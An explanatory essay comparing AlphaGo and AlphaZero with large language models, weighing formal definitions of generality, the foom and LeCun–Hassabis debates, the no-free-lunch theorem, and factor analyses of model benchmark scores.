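# Are large language models general-purpose systems or collections of narrow skills?

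## How does AlphaGo differ from a language model?

AlphaGo is a computer program built by DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google, to play the board game Go. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. A large language model is a program that continues text, and people use the same model to translate letters, write software and answer questions about tax. AlphaGo is a narrow system, able to do only the task or small family of tasks it was built for. A language model is general-purpose because one trained model performs many distinct tasks competently without anyone rebuilding it for each.

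Language models can clearly do a wider range of tasks than AlphaGo, but the reason is not obvious. Their skills might rely on shared internal machinery, or they might have a large collection of separate, narrow skills. Understanding how AlphaGo and language models work helps in weighing these two possibilities.

AlphaGo and language models both use neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic that turns one list of numbers into another. Training improves the outputs by gradually changing the adjustable numbers in that chain, called weights. The designers decide what the input and output numbers stand for, and training does not change that. Much of AlphaGo's narrowness follows from this decision.

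### AlphaGo Zero

The original AlphaGo used one network to propose moves and another to predict the winner. Google DeepMind says it first trained AlphaGo on thousands of expert games, then had it play against versions of itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, is simpler and stronger, so it is the better example. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes how it works.

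The network's only input is a stack of 17 grids filled with ones and zeros, each the size of a Go board, which has 19 × 19 = 361 intersections. Eight grids mark the current player's stones, now and at the seven previous steps, and eight more do the same for the opponent. The input includes this history because Go forbids certain repetitions, so the stones on the board do not fully determine which moves are legal. The last grid records whose turn it is. Together, the grids contain 6,137 numbers.

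The network outputs 362 probabilities, one for each intersection and one for passing. It also outputs a single number from −1 to 1, called the value, which estimates whether the current player will win. Both outputs share a long stack of layers, and only the last few layers are specific to each.

Silver and colleagues tested the effect of this sharing by comparing the combined network with two separate networks trained on the same games. The combined network was slightly worse at predicting moves but better at predicting winners, and it played about 600 Elo points stronger. (A 200-point lead on the Elo rating scale means winning about three games in four.) The researchers attributed part of the gain to faster computation, but more of it to the two jobs pushing the network towards a common representation. So even a program that only plays Go benefited from using the same parts for two different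 jobs.

The network's probabilities are only a first guess at a good move. To improve on them, AlphaGo Zero runs a tree search, which explores possible continuations of the game. Each simulation starts at the current position and works down the tree, choosing at every position s the move a that has the highest total of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q is the average value of the positions found beyond that move, P is the probability the network gave it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, the sum runs over all moves b from the same position, and c is a constant that sets how much to explore. Early on, the search favors moves with a high P. As it tries a move more often, the second term shrinks and the choice depends more on Q. When a simulation reaches a position new to the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search uses the value to update the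 averages along the path. After 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds, the program picks a move according to how often the search visited each one.

The network had a rating of 3,055 when it simply played its most probable move. Adding search raised the program's rating to 5,185.

What remains is where the weights come from. AlphaGo Zero got them by reinforcement learning, which is training from a reward for results instead of from examples of correct behaviour. The weights start out random, so the first games are nonsense. The program plays both sides, using search for every move, and stores three things for each position: the position itself, the search's move probabilities π, and the eventual result z (1 for a win, −1 for a loss). Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce

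l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises bad predictions of the winner. The second penalises move probabilities p that differ from those the search produced, and the third keeps the weights small. Search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so training the network to match the search improves it. The improved network then makes the search better, and the cycle repeats.

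After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, then won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. Commentators disagreed in 2017 over what these results showed about AI in general, but nobody disputed AlphaGo Zero's strength at Go.

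AlphaGo can't apply this strength to anything other than Go. If a user spelled out a French sentence in black and white stones, it would still respond with a point on the grid. It can't take a chess position as input either, because its grids record only where stones lie and whose they are, with no way to mark a bishop. Silver and colleagues listed what someone would have to replace before AlphaGo Zero could learn another game. The list contains the rules that the search uses to simulate play, the scoring method, the 19 × 19 input, and the assumption that a rotated or reflected board is equivalent to the original, but not the learning procedure.

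### One method, three networks

DeepMind tested that procedure on other games almost immediately. AlphaZero is AlphaGo Zero without the Go-specific parts. For example, it drops the assumption about rotation and reflection, because pawns in chess move in only one direction. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), Silver, Hubert and colleagues used the same algorithm and basic network design for all three games. They changed two settings between games: the amount of random exploration and the schedule for the size of the weight changes.

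Each game still needed its own way of representing positions and moves. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), an earlier account of the work, describes these representations.

| Game | Input | Moves the output can express | Training time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 119 grids of 8 × 8 | 4,672 | about 9 hours | 155 wins and 6 losses in 1,000 games against Stockfish |
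| Shogi | 362 grids of 9 × 9 | 11,259 | about 12 hours | won 91.2% of games against Elmo |
| Go | 17 grids of 19 × 19 | 362 | about 13 days | won 61% of games against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

These results are impressive because Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs, each tuned to a single game. But the table covers three different networks. DeepMind trained a separate one for each game, starting from random weights, and the chess network cannot play shogi.

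In *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) described "a single system" that had mastered three games. That description fits the training method, but no single network it produced had mastered all three. Just before the Lee Sedol match, Miles Brundage wrote in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that the field's progress had been mostly in "general approaches for building narrow systems", a description that also fits the later AlphaZero. He warned that such progress need not bring much progress towards general approaches for building general systems.

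### Language models

A language model starts from text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A long word such as "unbelievable" might become three tokens. The network receives a sequence of tokens and predicts the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To write, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the network again.

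So far this looks a good deal like Go. A position goes in, and probabilities for the next move come out. The first stage of training is similar too. Developers take a text with tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ and adjust the weights to reduce

−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

which is large whenever the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. This is the second term of AlphaGo Zero's formula, with the token a human writer chose in place of the search's recommendation.

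Silver and colleagues trained a Go network to predict the next move in records of human games, as a comparison for AlphaGo Zero. It predicted 60.4% of moves correctly in games it had not seen, but it was as narrow as AlphaGo Zero. Learning to predict the next item in a sequence of human choices therefore does not make a system broad by itself, because breadth also depends on what the sequences are about.

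A language model's training data covers nearly every subject. Developers train on web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code, often trillions of tokens. Predicting the next token of a chemistry textbook requires different information from predicting the next token of a French novel, and training adjusts a single set of weights to do both. The usual measure of the scale of training is training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train the model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token, so training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

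A model that has only been through this stage continues text, which isn't always useful. Given a question, it may write more questions, because exam papers list them one after another. Developers therefore fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as instructions paired with good answers. They then typically use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers to a problem, some procedure scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The score may come from a second network trained on people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. The rules of Go already provide a score, but for most written tasks someone has to create a way to score the answers.

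These later stages have become more important. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the International AI Safety Report, improvements in capability increasingly come from refining models for specific tasks after their initial training. Part of a model's breadth may therefore come from a lot of targeted practice rather than from one general process.

A user can also change what a language model does without changing its weights, by putting examples in the prompt, which is the text the user supplies. If a prompt reads "sea: mer, bread: pain, milk:", a capable model continues with "lait", without being told to translate into French and without further training. This is an easy case, because the model saw plenty of French in training, and the examples may only have indicated which existing skill to use. Even so, the user changed the task by typing a few words,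 whereas AlphaZero needed a new encoding and millions of games to learn chess.

This breadth also makes performance harder to measure. Two Go programs can play a hundred games against each other to show which is better. No comparable test exists for a system that translates and also writes code, so researchers score models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems that each cover only some tasks.

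### What the text interface does and does not explain

Consider three requests to the same model, with the same weights. The first is to put "The train leaves at noon" into German, and the model returns "Der Zug fährt um zwölf Uhr ab." The second asks for a Python function that gives the larger of two numbers:

`def larger(a, b): return a if a > b else b`

The third is a request for a plain summary of a lease clause: "This agreement shall renew for successive terms of twelve months unless the tenant gives written notice not less than sixty days before expiry." The model's summary is that the lease renews every year unless the tenant gives 60 days' written notice.

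These tasks have little in common except that people can write down both the problem and the solution. A language model can attempt all of them because its input and output can express anything that fits into text, whereas AlphaGo Zero's can express Go positions and moves. A user can even type out the moves of a Go game and ask a language model for the next one.

A language model's interface lets users pose many different tasks to one system, but it doesn't explain why the system does any of them well. A network with random weights has the same interface as a trained model. It accepts prompts about the lease, the train and the game of Go, and returns gibberish for all of them.

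Good answers also don't reveal how the model arrives at them. Suppose an engineer puts a translator, a code generator and a contract summariser behind a single text box, with a small program that forwards each request to the right one. The user would get good answers to all three kinds of request and could not tell this arrangement from a single model that uses the same machinery for every skill. Developers train a language model as one network on everything together, rather than assembling it from finished tools. But a network with many billions of weights has ample room for separate parts to take on separate jobs, and training favours whatever lowers the prediction error, whether the parts are shared or not. Nobody can tell from the answers alone whether training has produced shared machinery, separate parts or a mixture of the two.

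## What does it mean to call a system general?

People who call a system general may mean that it has breadth, shared machinery, or adaptability. A system has breadth if it does many different tasks competently. It has shared machinery if the same internal parts serve many different tasks. It has adaptability if it handles tasks nobody prepared it for, and does so well and with few resources.

A system can have breadth, shared machinery or adaptability without having the other two. The engineer's text box has breadth because it connects to a translator, a code generator and a contract summariser, but those tools share no machinery. AlphaGo Zero's network has shared machinery, since most of its layers serve both move prediction and winner prediction, but it plays only Go. AlphaZero's training procedure has some adaptability, because it worked for three games, but each network it produced played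 only one.

Much of the argument about whether AI is general is between people who mean different things by the word. Several researchers have tried to settle the matter with a formula, which shows exactly what each of them counts as generality.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed dozens of existing definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into mathematics:

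Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, which is any rule that picks the next action from the history so far. The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. An environment is anything that takes in actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and the definition includes only environments where the total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

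Environments must have unequal weights because there are infinitely many of them, and equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 for the kth number also fits those four numbers, but it gives 58 as the next one, and an examiner would mark that answer wrong because a simpler rule fits.

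Legg and Hutter applied the definition to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue gets nearly the full reward at chess and almost nothing elsewhere. If describing chess took 500 bits and describing a simple guessing game took 20, a perfect score at the guessing game would add 2⁴⁸⁰ times as much to Υ as a perfect score at chess. Deep Blue therefore ranks below a very crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward and usually repeats the best one. Legg and Hutter pointed out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reprogrammed it.

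The definition combines breadth with adaptability. An agent enters each environment without knowing its rules and has to learn them from the rewards, so a high total requires learning quickly in many different environments. The definition doesn't require the agent to use shared machinery across them, because the formula doesn't restrict the agent's internal workings.

Nobody can calculate Υ, since no program can compute K for every environment. The ranking of two agents can also change with the programming language used to measure program length, although Legg and Hutter expected this to matter little for highly capable agents. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as the motivation for the definition. The weights determine which tasks count, and the simplest environments are not obviously the ones people care about. Legg and Hutter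 wondered whether humans would score much above some learning algorithms, given how much of the brain processes input from the human senses.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected to judging machines by their skills at all. He argued that developers can reach any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge about it (priors) or supplying more training data (experience). His example is a lookup table that stores video game situations with a good action for each. In a new situation, it uses the action for the most similar stored one. With enough stored situations, the table will play any game for which a developer can generate unlimited data, but it will never get better at learning a different game.

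Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) puts the definition into words as the speed of skill acquisition divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that the system needed. Chollet also credits a system more for tasks that differ a great deal from what it has met before, and he measures all of this over a stated range of tasks. Leaving out the information theory that makes each quantity precise, the idea is roughly

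efficiency = (skill gained × unfamiliarity of the tasks) / (priors + experience)

averaged over the range. This is adaptability, with the cost of learning made explicit.

A task has to be new to the developer as well as to the system. An engineer can work out the trick behind a type of IQ-test puzzle and write a program that applies it. The program then solves new puzzles of that type, but the engineer did the thinking. Chollet distinguished between handling new examples of a known task, such as telling cats from dogs in new photographs; handling unforeseen situations across a whole domain, such as driving anywhere; and handling entirely new kinds of task, which he thought only humans and perhaps some animals could do. In 2019 he placed the neural networks of the day in the first category. That judgement predates today's language models, and finding out how far it still holds requires tests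 on unfamiliar problems, including Chollet's own ARC puzzles.

Under this definition, how efficient a language model looks depends heavily on whether its training data is counted. The model that continued "sea: mer, bread: pain, milk:" with "lait" needed only two examples in the prompt, but the French in its training data also belongs in the denominator, whether counted as experience or as priors. Including it makes the model look much less efficient.

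One can reasonably object that efficiency leaves out something people want from the word. Legg and Hutter asked whether a young child, who learns fast but can do little, is as intelligent as an adult. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts skill-acquisition efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive notion reduces to it. A firm that needs its contracts translated cares how good the translations are, and cares little how much text the model needed to learn to produce them.

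### Generality with difficulty taken into account

Even if one only wants to measure breadth, counting passed tasks isn't enough. For example, a test might have ten French tasks and ten programming tasks, each set graded from difficulty 1 to 10. System A passes the five easiest tasks in each field, while system B passes all ten French tasks and no programming tasks. Both score 50%, but most people would call A more general.

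Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, proposed a way to capture the difference. Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that a system passes. Its capability is the area under that curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Its spread depends on how far the successes stretch towards the hard end:

S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh

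Generality is 1/S, where S is the spread. A system that passes every task up to some difficulty and no task beyond it has a spread of zero, and so infinite generality.

For system A, ψ is 1 up to difficulty 5 and 0 after that. Capability is 5, M is 12.5, and the spread is √(25 − 25) = 0. For system B, ψ is ½ up to difficulty 10, because it passes the French task and fails the programming task at every level. Capability is again 5, but M is 25, and the spread is √(50 − 25) = 5. The table also includes system C, which passes only the five hardest tasks in each field.

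| System | Tasks passed | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | five easiest in both fields | 5 | 0 | infinite |
| B | all ten in French, none in programming | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| C | five hardest in both fields | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

High generality has the advantage of making a system predictable. If A passes a task of difficulty 4, an observer can infer that it will pass every task of difficulty 3. Predicting B's results also requires knowing the task's field.

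System C shows a limit of the metric. C works in two fields and B in only one, yet C scores as less general because the formula includes the difficulty of each task but not its field. The score therefore depends on how the tasks are graded. Suppose an examiner decides that all programming is harder than all French, and regrades the programming tasks as 11 to 20. B now passes everything up to difficulty 10 and nothing above, so its generality is infinite. A passes tasks 1 to 5 and 11 to 15, and its spread rises to 7.1. The specialist, B, now scores as more general than the generalist, A, although neither system's abilities have changed.

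This problem also arises in practice. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs for sorting iris flowers into species, the most general program under one measure of difficulty was not the most general under another. The metric works best where difficulty has an independent basis, as with letter-series puzzles, which the researchers graded by the computation needed to produce each one. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions reached high capability on these puzzles but had lower generality than most of the 48 human participants. They solved some hard series that followed such progressions but missed easy ones that followed other patterns.

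Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that evaluators of language models should measure generality and stop assuming that a single real trait called intelligence lies behind it. They first define generality as average performance across an environment of tasks, which makes A and B equally general. Later they argue that averages can't tell such systems apart and adopt the spread approach. This inconsistency doesn't undermine their main point, that someone can measure how broadly a model performs without any theory of why. Predicting its performance on tasks outside the test set is harder, because that requires some reason, such as shared machinery, to expect success to carry over.

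### AlphaGo Zero and the toolbox

Shared machinery was a major issue in an argument that followed AlphaGo Zero's publication in October 2017. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, and Robin Hanson, an economist, had earlier debated whether one AI system could improve so fast that it overtook the rest of the world, which they called "foom". Part of that debate was about whether a powerful system would need thousands of specialised components and a great deal of accumulated knowledge. If it did, no single project could easily get ahead of everyone else.

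In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) read AlphaGo Zero as evidence for simple, general architectures. DeepMind discarded all the knowledge of Go that players had built up over centuries and got a simpler, stronger program. Yudkowsky conceded that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI", but argued that a system this simple shouldn't have done so well if capability depended on many domain-specific parts.

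Hanson replied that computer science had long had simple tools that beat humans at tasks scattered across many fields. Software sorts lists better than people do, and linear regression, which relies on simple operations such as matrix inversion, beats them at many predictions. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool. Programmers still solve most problems with complicated combinations of tools, and managing that complexity is usually the hard part. He expected strong, broad systems to be complicated combinations too, and estimated that human-level breadth might take centuries at past rates of progress.

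A commenter on the exchange clarified Hanson's position with an analogy to a toolbox. A saw, a drill and a screwdriver each do one narrow thing, and none is specific to one kind of furniture, but a carpenter can combine them to build almost any piece. The toolbox has breadth because its tools cover the subtasks well, and the same screwdriver is used for both wardrobes and chests of drawers. A network could similarly have many parts that each compute something narrow but serve a wide range of tasks. Those tasks would then share machinery without relying on one all-purpose reasoning engine.

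AlphaGo Zero is weak evidence in this dispute. It showed that one simple procedure can produce extreme skill in a closed game, which bears on how adaptable the procedure is, but the resulting network could only play Go. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Yudkowsky's post some years later, thought that much of the argument applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models. They had a standard architecture and a lot of computing power, and they beat various more specialised algorithms without any fine-tuning. These models are better evidence for Yudkowsky because each could do many different tasks. They also make Hanson's "centuries" look far too long.

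Both Yudkowsky and Hanson can find some support in language models. As Yudkowsky would expect, nobody has to write a separate component for each subject. But the models learn from a vast amount of human writing, and so draw on accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did without. The code that defines a language model is also short, but its trained weights run to billions of numbers, which may contain Hanson's messy combination of tools. Evidence that a broad network relies on a few simple mechanisms for most of its skills would count against Hanson. Evidence that nearly every skill has a separate mechanism, or that each new field needs new hand-built parts, would count against Yudkowsky.

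### Are humans general?

Eight years later, two of the best-known people in AI disagreed over whether general intelligence exists. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reported the exchange in December 2025. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that the concept makes no sense because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, and human intelligence is highly specialised. "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion," he said. He gave chess as evidence, since machines play it far better than people, who lack the memory and speed to search through many sequences of moves.

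Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he called brains "extremely general", arguing that a system with the right architecture can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He considered both brains and large AI models to be approximations of such a system. He also used the chess example to support his own view, saying it is amazing that a species that evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

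LeCun's chess argument relies on a very demanding notion of breadth. It shows that humans are far from the best possible chess players. But a broad system only has to do many tasks competently, which it can do even if a specialist beats it at each one.

The argument from computability has the opposite fault, because its standard for generality is too low. An ordinary laptop can also compute anything computable, given unlimited memory and time. Legg and Hutter noted that success in the very long run might not require much intelligence, since a program that blindly tries every possible solution will eventually find one that works. People usually admire human learning because it works within one lifetime and from modest amounts of evidence. Hassabis's remark about hunter-gatherers is therefore much stronger, since it concerns adaptability that real people have shown with finite brains.

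Chollet had described the same facts six years earlier by comparing intelligence with physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim, climb and play basketball, a far wider range of activities than human bodies evolved for, but would die at once on the surface of Venus. Chollet concluded that human abilities are general "in a limited sense". He saw similar limits in mental abilities, since people are good at finding short routes on a flat map, much worse in three dimensions and helpless in four. LeCun could accept all of this, so his remaining disagreement with Hassabis is largely about whether to measure generality against all conceivable tasks or only those that people have reason to care about.

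### The no-free-lunch theorem

Behind the larger denominator is a piece of mathematics that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Take any two search algorithms, a₁ and a₂, that look for high scores among a finite set of options without trying the same option twice. Let f be a function that assigns a score to each option, and let y₁, …, yₘ be the scores an algorithm finds in its first m tries. Then

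Σ P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, a₁) = Σ P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, a₂)

where both sums run over every possible function f. Averaged over all possible problems, in other words, the two algorithms do equally well. A clever search does no better than a random one.

A small prediction problem shows why such results hold. A program is given the first three digits of a four-digit string of zeros and ones and has to guess the fourth. Each of the eight possible openings can be followed by either 0 or 1, so every rule for guessing is right on exactly 8 of the 16 possible strings, whether it repeats the third digit, copies the second or always answers 0.

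If only the strings 0000, 1111, 0101 and 1010 ever occur, copying the second digit is always right, while repeating the third is right only half the time. The theorem still holds, but it is no longer relevant because the possible strings don't all occur equally often.

Real tasks are like the second case. The theorem's average gives equal weight to every possible function, and nearly all of those functions are noise. A counting argument shows how few have any pattern. Fewer than one in 500 strings of zeros and ones can have a description at least ten digits shorter than the string, because there are too few short descriptions. English text, computer code and photographs all compress far more than this. A learner that expects the kinds of patterns found in the real world can therefore do better on a great many real tasks than one that doesn't.

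The theorem rules out a learner that works without any assumptions about its problems, which supports Hassabis's concession that a finite system must specialise somewhat. It does not establish how narrow the specialisation must be, and "whatever people write down" may be narrow enough. It also does not rule out ranking agents over all computable environments, as Legg and Hutter do, because equal weighting produces the tie and they weight simple environments more heavily.

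### The case for specialisation

In February 2026, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, presented LeCun's side of the argument at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They propose that AI research replace its goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI) with systems that can quickly learn to exceed humans at any important task, including tasks that humans can't do. They would measure progress by the speed of adaptation. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition, but they refuse to call it general and don't want human performance as the yardstick.

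They reply to Hassabis that people have finite memory, time and attention, so even if a brain could compute anything in principle, it can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They are right about the facts, but they are again measuring generality against every conceivable problem.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialists will outperform generalists on real tasks, partly citing the no-free-lunch theorem. The theorem doesn't support that conclusion, for the reason just given. Their separate argument is that if a developer divides a finite amount of energy among more and more tasks, each task's share shrinks towards zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should do those better. For example, they doubt that an AI that has to fold both proteins and laundry would match a dedicated protein-folding system such as DeepMind's AlphaFold unless it contained something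 like a specialist.

This argument assumes that effort spent on one task is lost to the others. Proteins and laundry seem to have little in common, but translating French and summarising French contracts overlap a lot, and practice at one may improve the other if the same machinery serves both. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure. They write that it can also hurt, an effect called negative transfer, when the tasks compete for space in the network or pull the weights in opposite directions. Experiments are needed to determine how often each happens in a large language model.

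They also point to models that route each input to a subset of their weights, and take this as a sign that even seemingly general models perform best by specialising internally. If they are right, such models share less machinery across tasks than their single set of weights suggests, though the models would be just as broad.

One could test the paper's claim about performance fairly directly by training a specialist and a general-purpose model with the same resources for a task and comparing them. If general-purpose models regularly matched or beat the specialists, in areas as different as proteins and contracts, the case for specialisation would be much weaker. AlphaFold's success shows that targeting one problem works very well, but not how a generalist with similar resources would have done.

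### Do current models already qualify?

Chen, Belkin and two colleagues (2026) published the opposite conclusion in the same month. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article in Nature, they argue that today's language models are already generally intelligent. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they reason that general intelligence requires breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within those domains. It doesn't require a human-like design, perfection or mastery of every task, the last two of which individual people also lack, or superhuman ability, which nobody expects of people. They conclude that language models meet this standard if individual humans do.

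Chen and colleagues support the claim with tiers of increasingly demanding evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation. In a test by other researchers at the same university, judges picked the language model GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. The expert tier includes gold-medal results at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. Chen and colleagues think leading models have reached both tiers. They don't claim that models have reached the superhuman tier, which requires revolutionary discoveries that few people ever make.

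This argument concerns breadth, with humans as the reference point. Some objections concern which tasks should count. Goldfeder and colleagues cite the coffee test, attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. A language model can't do that by itself. Chen and colleagues reply to objections of this kind with the example of Stephen Hawking, who worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech without anyone thinking him less intelligent. His example is a good answer to the claim that intelligence requires movement, but it doesn't show that a system that has only ever processed text or images would know what to do in a kitchen.

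*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply to the article, objects that Chen and colleagues shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI". This matters because AGI has many definitions. Goldfeder and colleagues sort them by whether a system must already do tasks or be able to learn them, and by whether the tasks are all possible ones, all important ones or only those that humans can do. A reader who takes AGI to mean a system that can learn any human job will think the article is making a claim about adaptability, but most of its evidence is about what models can already do. According to Johnson, Chen and colleagues count instant learning among the unfair demands that the AI industry makes, because people don't meet it either.

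In people, broad skill is usually good evidence of adaptability. A student who passes an organic chemistry exam had to learn the subject, and can probably learn others. Chollet's objection to judging machines by skill applies to language models. A model may have been trained on thousands of similar questions, so its exam result alone doesn't show how much it could learn from a few.

Evidence against Chen and colleagues' claim could include whole domains of ordinary human thinking in which the best models do badly. Discovering that a model consists of many separate narrow parts would not refute the claim, because they explicitly don't require a human-like design. It would, however, matter for judging whether strong results in law and mathematics predict how the same model will do in an untested field.

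## Do a model's scores on different tasks rise and fall together?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Charles Spearman, a British psychologist, reported this in 1904 and explained it with a single general ability, which he called g. Psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold, meaning that scores on every pair of tests correlate positively.

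Language models show the same pattern. A model that beats its rivals at law questions will usually beat them at mathematics and code too. Several quite different causes could produce these correlations, so we can't follow Spearman and conclude from them alone that the same mechanism handles all three subjects.

### From a table of scores to a general factor

Suppose four models take three tests and get these scores out of 100.

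| Model | French | Code | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 50 | 20 | 55 |
| L | 60 | 40 | 45 |
| M | 70 | 30 | 65 |
| N | 80 | 50 | 75 |

An analyst first subtracts each test's average (65 for French, 35 for code and 60 for contracts) from each model's score, to make hard and easy tests comparable. Model N then scores +15 on all three tests, while K scores −15 on French and code and −5 on contracts. Analysts usually also divide by each test's spread, but that would change nothing here because the three tests have the same spread.

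To find the correlation between French and code, we multiply each model's two deviations and add the results, which gives (−15)(−15) + (−5)(5) + (5)(−5) + (15)(15) = 400. If each model had the same deviation on both tests, the total would be 500, so the correlation is 400/500 = 0.8. French and contracts also correlate at 0.8, and code and contracts at 0.4. All three correlations are positive, so this small table has a positive manifold.

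Principal component analysis then measures how much of the variation in the table a single number per model can capture. That number is a weighted sum of the model's deviations, with the weights chosen to make the sum vary as much as possible between models. (The squared weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always increase the variation.) Here the best weights are about 0.64 for French and 0.54 each for code and contracts. The models' sums are −20.5, −8.6, 3.2 and 25.9, and their squares add up to about 1,174. The squares of all twelve deviations in the table add up to 1,500, so this weighted sum, called the first principal component, accounts for 78% of the variance.

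The second component does the same for the remaining variation. In this table it is the difference between code and contract scores, and it accounts for another 20% of the variation. For example, it shows that L is better at code and worse at contracts than you would expect from its overall standing.

Factor analysis is a similar method. In its simplest form, it assumes that each score is a general factor multiplied by the test's loading, plus a part specific to that test. The loading measures how strongly scores on the test depend on the factor. Two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Software searches for the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations, and the analyst checks whether one factor is enough to account for them.

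Parallel analysis is a common check. The analyst shuffles each column of the table separately, which destroys any real correlation between columns, then recalculates the components. This is repeated thousands of times, and only components larger than those from the shuffled data count as real.

The resulting percentages need some care. If every pair among p tests correlates at r, the first component's share is

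(1 + (p − 1)r) / p

If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the first principal component explains 75% of the variance in scores when there are two tests, but only 55% when there are ten. A higher percentage in one study therefore doesn't always mean stronger correlations.

The result also depends on which models are in the table. Adding a specialist translator that scores 90 in French and 0 on both other tests lowers the correlation between French and code from 0.8 to −0.25. A positive manifold is a property of a group of models, and almost all the models in the studies below were built for general use. None of the studies includes AlphaGo, for example, which was built only to play Go.

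### One factor or several?

Two early studies disagreed about how many factors underlie models' scores. Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models in 2023 and found three factors, according to the *ADELE technical blog*: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks in 2024 and found one dominant factor. According to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), that factor accounts for about 66% of the variance. In people, the first component of a set of mental tests typically accounts for 40–60%.

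Ilić and Gignac preferred to call the general factor they found achievement rather than intelligence. They thought it resembled accumulated knowledge, and they saw little evidence that the models could solve new kinds of problem. This is Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence, which still applies when scores share a general factor.

A larger and more recent set of benchmarks also gave a single factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks covering science, programming, mathematics, instruction following and work with software tools. The factor, which parallel analysis supported, accounted for 75% of the variance. Loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, which contains very hard expert questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level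 science questions.

Models' scores on creative tasks also tend to rise and fall together. *AGC-Bench* (2026) scored 83 models in six creative domains, and one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance. This factor remained after controlling for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar abstract problems, so the creativity scores measure more than reasoning.

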